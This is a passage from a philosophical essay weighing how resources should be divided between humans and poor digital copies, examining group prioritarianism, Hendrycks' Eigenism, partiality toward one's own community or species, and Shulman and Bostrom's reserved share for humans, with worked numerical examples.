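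Exempting humans could also take little from poor copies, provided the human share was small. Suppose one human and a million copies have 500,000 units between them. If the human keeps 50 units, which is 0.01% of the total, and the copies share the rest equally, each copy has 0.49995 units, compared with 0.5 if the copies had everything. If one human and 100 copies have only 100 units and the human still keeps 50, each copy has 0.5 units instead of 1. As humans came to own a smaller share of the total, as Hanson expects, there would be less reason to take it from them.

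The exemption would last only as long as the law did. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds could vote and vastly outnumbered humans, democratic principles would entitle them to control the property system as well as the transfer payments. Hanson hopes that ems would leave human property alone because they would rely on the same legal and financial institutions, much as workers today don't seize the savings of the retired. Caplan objects that ems would live through so many generations in one human year that even a 0.5% chance of each generation expropriating humanity would add up to around 40% per human year. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that he meant only to offer "a reasonable hope" and can say little about what would happen to humans after the age of em, which he expects to last a year or two.

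## Views that favour humans who are not the worst off

Priority weights and sufficiency floors stop favouring humans once enough digital minds are worse off. Other principles could still keep a share for humans. We could compare groups instead of individuals, weight individuals by their ties to an existing community, allow humans to favour other humans, or set a share aside. Most of these proposals were made for cases where digital minds are very well off, so it is less clear how they apply when digital minds are poor.

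### Priority for groups

Hong (2024) begins *Group prioritarianism* with a problem about replacing humans. Suppose ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times the welfare of a happy human, could live on the resources that support that human. Utilitarians must accept that replacing the human would make the world better, and so must prioritarians who value each life by the square root of its welfare. Repeating the replacement would eventually leave no humans.

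Hong's solution is to apply the concave function to each group's total welfare. If *H* is the total for humans and *D* the total for digital minds, the value of an outcome is:

- *V* = *g*(*H*) + *g*(*D*)

The more total welfare a group has, the less good it does to give any of its members another unit. Hong motivates this with an example in which two job applicants are equally qualified and equally well off, but one belongs to a historically marginalised group. Many people think hiring that applicant would do more good, and Hong suggests that this is because the benefit also goes to a worse-off group.

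Suppose digital minds get 1,000 times as much welfare as humans from the same resources. If humans receive a share *x* and digital minds a share *y*, the square-root version maximises √*x* + √(1,000*y*). This sum is largest when a little more would add the same value in either group, which happens when *y* is 1,000 times *x*, so humans get about 0.1% of resources. With a logarithm instead of a square root, the difference in efficiency doesn't affect the division, and each group gets half. The calculation is the same as for one human and one copy, with groups in place of individuals, so a weight of 1/*w*² would give humans about 97%.

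In the earlier case, one human has a stipulated welfare of 50 and 100 copies have 5 each. Each copy is much worse off than the human, but the copies' total welfare is 500, so as a group they count as ten times better off. The table compares ordinary priority with Hong's version.

| Priority weight | Human's final welfare, individual priority | Human's final welfare, group priority | Each copy's final welfare, group priority |
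|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√*w* | 0.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 1/*w* | 1.0 | 50 | 5 |
| 1/*w*² | 3.1 | 76 | 2.4 |

With a weight of 1/*w*, the human keeps everything. With 1/*w*², the copies have to give about half of what they own to the human, who is already ten times better off. Further copying makes their position worse, because each new copy adds to the group's total. If there were 1,000 copies at 5, they would have to give up resources even with a weight of 1/*w*, until the human was at 275 and each copy at 2.75.

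Hong accepts that the view can favour a small benefit to a better-off individual over a large benefit to a worse-off one. Hong argues that we have to accept this to stop needy digital minds whose welfare is just below the human average from crowding out human needs. That may be reasonable when the digital minds are nearly as well off as humans, but it is much harder to accept when they have a tenth of a human's welfare.

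Hong finds another case, "Neglect the masses", more worrying. The Few are a handful of extremely well-off royals, and the Masses are an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. A rare resource could either double the welfare of everyone in the Masses or create one more member of the Few, whose life would be just okay. If the Masses are numerous enough and *g* is concave enough, group prioritarianism favours creating the extra royal.

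The logarithm is not concave enough for that. Under it, doubling a group's welfare has the same value whatever the group's size, and one okay life would not double the total of the Few. But it has similar results in less extreme cases. Suppose ten royals each have a welfare of 100 and a billion poor people each have a welfare of 1. Giving each royal one more unit raises their group's total by 1%, while doubling the welfare of five million of the poor raises theirs by only 0.5%, so the royals would get the resource.

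One of Hong's replies is to measure a group's welfare differently. On a view defended by Thomas Hurka, the total matters most in a small population and the average matters more as the population grows. A vast number of poor lives would then no longer make a group well off. But this change can also weaken the protection for humans. With a weight of 1/*w*², judging both groups by their averages would cut the human's final welfare from 76 to 24 and raise each copy's from 2.4 to 7.6. (With a weight of 1/*w* it would make no difference, because a group's total and its average rise by the same percentage.)

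Hong's other reply is to accept the result, since humans are the Few compared with insects. Hong adds that always favouring the Masses might give all human resources to insects, or to a swarm of AIs with even less welfare, while favouring the group with the highest average welfare would give everything to super-beneficiaries. Group priority is meant to be a middle way, and it does protect humans in both cases, but it favours them over poor copies by counting those copies as rich.

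### Which groups count

The results also depend on how we divide individuals into groups. If everyone belongs to one group, Hong's view becomes something like utilitarianism, and if each individual is a separate group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism. An intermediate option is to treat the 100 copies as ten clans of ten. With a weight of 1/*w*, the human and the ten clans each get an equal share of the resources, and the human's final welfare falls from 50 to 9.1.

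Hong suggests that relevant groups should usually help explain large differences in welfare. This condition excludes groups based on surnames or hair count. It separates humans from super-beneficiaries, but less clearly from poor copies. If copies are poor because they own nothing, the relevant groups might be owners and non-owners, and a destitute human would belong with the copies.

Hong also allows other grounds for recognising a group. China's Cantonese speakers may need their own schools and news channels even if they are as well off as the majority. Similarly, humans surrounded by AIs with similar welfare might need human schools and recreation centres. This is a good reason to provide for human needs, but it isn't a reason for humans to have ten times as much welfare.

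Hong thinks we have to choose groups partly by asking which transfers between them seem right. But people who disagree about transfers from humans to copies will then disagree about the groups too. Group totals can also conflict with the concern for oppressed groups that makes the view attractive. If nine oppressed people are at 10 and their one oppressor is at 50, the oppressed have a total of 90 and count as the better-off group. Similarly, humans who lived on the work of a huge population of copies could have a lower total than the copies and so count as the worse-off group.

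### Weighting minds by their connections

*Eigenism*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, gives more weight to individuals with closer ties to whoever is making the decision. For a person or community, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare, *w*, multiplied by their connectedness, *c*:

- *S* = *c*₁*w*₁ + *c*₂*w*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*w*ₙ

Connectedness is roughly the share of a person's or community's "pattern" of memories, values and relationships that an individual carries. Individuals who carry the same information divide the credit for it. Hendrycks estimates, for illustration, that a typical person's connectedness is 0.577 to themselves, 0.093 to a spouse, 0.020 to a best friend and less than a trillionth to a foreign stranger.

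Hendrycks asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for a digital utility monster. The answer is no, because the mayor holds the city in trust for its community, and the monster has no part in the community's history. This reason doesn't depend on how well off the monster is, so it would also apply to a poor one.

Suppose a community of 100 humans, each at welfare level 50, makes 900 copies, each at level 5. The copies share only generic features with the humans, such as a language and general knowledge, which make up a tenth of the community's pattern. As 90% of the population, the copies are credited with 90% of that tenth. Their total connectedness is therefore 0.09, and the humans' is 0.91. Making the copies lowers the value of the outcome from 50 to about 46, because some of the weight moves from well-off humans to poor copies. However many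 copies are made, their total connectedness cannot exceed 0.1.

Once the copies exist, doubling their welfare from 5 to 10 would add 0.09 × 5 = 0.45. Taking one unit from each human would subtract 0.91. The humans therefore shouldn't give up even 2% of their welfare to double the welfare of nine times as many copies.

But Hendrycks does not want digital minds to remain strangers, and expects them to gain weight by taking on roles and forming lasting relationships. The estimated weight of a trusted AI companion is 0.070, three and a half times that of a best friend. Eigenism therefore protects humans only from the claims of unfamiliar digital minds. Short-lived copies might be the worst off, but they would have the least chance to become familiar.

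### Whether duplicates make suffering matter less

The prioritarian variant of Eigenism replaces each *w* with a concave function and lets the strength of priority, *p*, differ between individuals. Hendrycks suggests a *p* near 0 for a clone that someone could restore from a backup, and a high *p* for someone irreplaceable, such as a spouse or a rural town's only doctor.

For a life below zero, the variant gives one unit of relief a weight of (1 − *w*)ᵖ. Suppose a unique mind with a *p* of 1 and a backed-up copy with a *p* of 0 are both suffering at −9. One unit of relief then has a weight of 10 for the unique mind and 1 for the copy. If the copy is one of 100 identical copies, it has a hundredth of the connectedness of a single mind carrying the same information. Relieving one copy would then count for a thousandth as much as relieving the unique mind, and relieving all 100 would count for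 a tenth as much.

Above zero, the formula has the opposite effect. The weight is 1/(*w* + 1)ᵖ, so a lower *p* makes each unit of welfare count for more. At a welfare of 5, a human with a *p* of 1 has a weight of 1/6, while a replaceable copy with a *p* of 0 has a weight of 1. A copy whose life was poor but worth living would therefore lose out only through its low connectedness. Only copies in agony would lose priority for being replaceable, which is hard to defend on prioritarian grounds.

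The blog post *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects to any discount for duplicates. Suppose Bob is being tortured, and a million new copies of him are created and tortured too. If his moral weight were divided among the copies, creating them would be no worse than creating nobody. Under such a discount, ten billion tortured copies of Bob could matter less than one unique person in mild discomfort.

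This objection seems decisive for pain, since a copy in pain feels no better when another copy feels the same pain. But duplicates may still make deletion less bad. Hendrycks compares deleting 999 of 1,000 identical AIs to shredding 999 of the last 1,000 copies of *Hamlet*, which would leave the play intact. Yoshizawa and Kanai likewise argue that if welfare depends on desires or agency, deleting the original after its contents have moved elsewhere need not frustrate its interests, because its projects continue. The comparison with *Hamlet* weakens as copies form different memories, as Hendrycks, Yoshizawa and Kanai all recognise.

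Hendrycks could reply that low connectedness doesn't permit cruelty. On this account, people have stronger reasons not to harm strangers than to help them, because everyone benefits from a society that condemns cruelty. This reasoning might protect copies whose treatment was public and who could take part in such a society. It would give less protection to copies on a private server, whose suffering nobody else would discover.

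A more impartial theory can also discount duplicates. According to MacAskill's *The Saturation View*, the value of a life depends partly on how many similar lives already exist, so each additional near-duplicate adds less value. This gives a reason not to fill the world with identical happy minds. The view would favour varied human lives over another million similar copies, but if it applied to suffering in the same way, it would have the same difficulty with Bob.

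### Duties to one's own community or species

Bostrom and Shulman point out that parents can have special obligations to their own children while accepting that other children have the same moral status. Humans could similarly accept that copies have full moral status and still put other humans first.

Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* compares favouring humans over digital minds with how most states now give more welfare support to their own citizens than to foreigners, even when the foreigners are poorer, would benefit more and are just as worthy of aid. This practice is a better precedent for keeping resources from poor copies than priority to the worse off is, because it already favours people who are not the worst off. But cosmopolitan critics think nationality shouldn't make so much difference, and the practice isn't right just because it is common.

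Partiality would also have to be very strong to protect a well-off human from poor copies. With a weight of 1/*w*, a copy at 0.5 has a claim to the next unit 100 times as strong as that of the human at 50. If we multiplied human claims by 10, the human would end up with a welfare of 9.1 instead of 1.0 in the case with 100 copies, and 5.4 with 1,000 copies. Multiplying by 100 would let the human keep all 50 units however many copies there were, but it would also mean giving one unit of welfare to a human rather than 99 units to a copy that was just as badly off. Many people who would save their own child before two strangers would reject partiality that strong.

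Partiality towards a community gives different results from partiality towards a species. Shulman and Bostrom consider the principle that we owe more to those closely integrated into our social lives. They reply that digital minds might work as our administrators, advisers, factory workers and personal assistants, and could have closer ties to us than humans on the other side of the world do. A city that put its own community first might then help a poor digital clerk before a poor human abroad.

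A company could exploit this principle by erasing its digital workers every evening, so that they never formed lasting ties and never became members of the community, even though they did its work. A fairer test of membership would count contribution as well as friendship, but it would strengthen the claims of most working copies.

Partiality towards the species would include distant humans and exclude the clerk. Its defenders have to explain why species matters when race does not, and to answer Shulman and Bostrom's warning that people have used similar views to justify oppression. This history is a reason for suspicion when a dominant group defends its advantages over poorer workers by appealing to what kind of beings they are. It doesn't prove that every preference for humans is unjust, since few people object to parents favouring their children.

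Shulman and Bostrom add that digital minds may differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat, so our duties to some of them may differ from our duties to humans. They say this does not apply to close emulations of human brains. An emulation might be someone's mother, with her memories and her love for her children. Loyalty to family would favour her over human strangers, though loyalty to the species might not.

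Even strong partiality justifies withholding aid from outsiders better than it justifies taking what belongs to them. A country may fund its own hospitals before helping poor foreigners, but it may not seize their wages. If humans were rich because they had kept what digital minds earned, caring more about each other would not justify keeping it.

### A reserved share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom's compromise gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. People who disagree about the value of humans and digital minds could all prefer this division to a gamble on getting everything or nothing, so no one has to decide how much partiality is justified.

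Giving humans 0.01% of resources would take little from super-beneficiaries. If their welfare were proportional to their resources, one with a welfare of 5,000 would fall to 4,999.5. With a weight of 1/*w*, that loss would matter even less than the same loss to a poor copy. But 0.01% would match what humans have today only if total resources grew 10,000-fold. The compromise would therefore be useless to humans in the early years of digital minds unless humans kept a much larger share at first.

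In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest several minimum shares. Every person might have a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources, or 0.0008% in total for eight billion people. With less confidence, they suggest that present-day humanity might control about 10%.

The difference matters if the other claimants are poor. In the earlier example, an em lawyer earns $1,100 a year and costs $1,000 to run. If a tax on em incomes paid for the human share, a rate of 0.01% would cost her 11 cents a year. A rate of 10% would cost her $110, and she could no longer pay for her hardware. Some copies would have to stop running until wages rose enough to cover the tax.

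Even the smaller share could do a lot of good elsewhere. Suppose a million humans have 50 units each, which is 0.01% of an economy of 500 billion units, and a trillion copies divide the rest. Spreading the human share evenly among the copies would raise each one's welfare by only 0.0005, but this adds up to 500 million units of welfare, ten times what the humans would lose. Concentrated on the neediest, it could bring 33 million copies from 5 up to a floor of 20. Forgoing the transfer would be only a small loss for each of the trillion copies, but that doesn't make the humans any worse off, so a prioritarian would still favour a transfer.

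If super-beneficiaries held most of the other 99.99%, they could help the copies while sacrificing much less than humans would, and the human share could stay as it was. The compromise is therefore easier to defend when someone richer than humans can meet the copies' needs than when the copies can turn only to humans.

Shulman and Bostrom's own version would have any consensus policy limit the potential for producing extreme suffering, even if that left humans somewhat worse off, and their later paper gives great weight to reducing severe suffering. A reserved share could come with the condition that humans contribute to preventing or relieving such suffering. The condition would protect a tortured copy, but not a copy whose life was merely much poorer than a human's.

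The compromise would also need lasting support from digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds with high welfare who want to preserve the compromise, but ask whether it would be wrong to engineer their preferences this way. They note that parents already teach children to respect existing institutions, though many people would object to instilling such respect by genetic engineering. The objection seems stronger if the minds are poor, because poor copies designed to support the human share would be unable to object to an arrangement that kept them poor. Super-beneficiaries designed to support it would give up almost nothing they needed.
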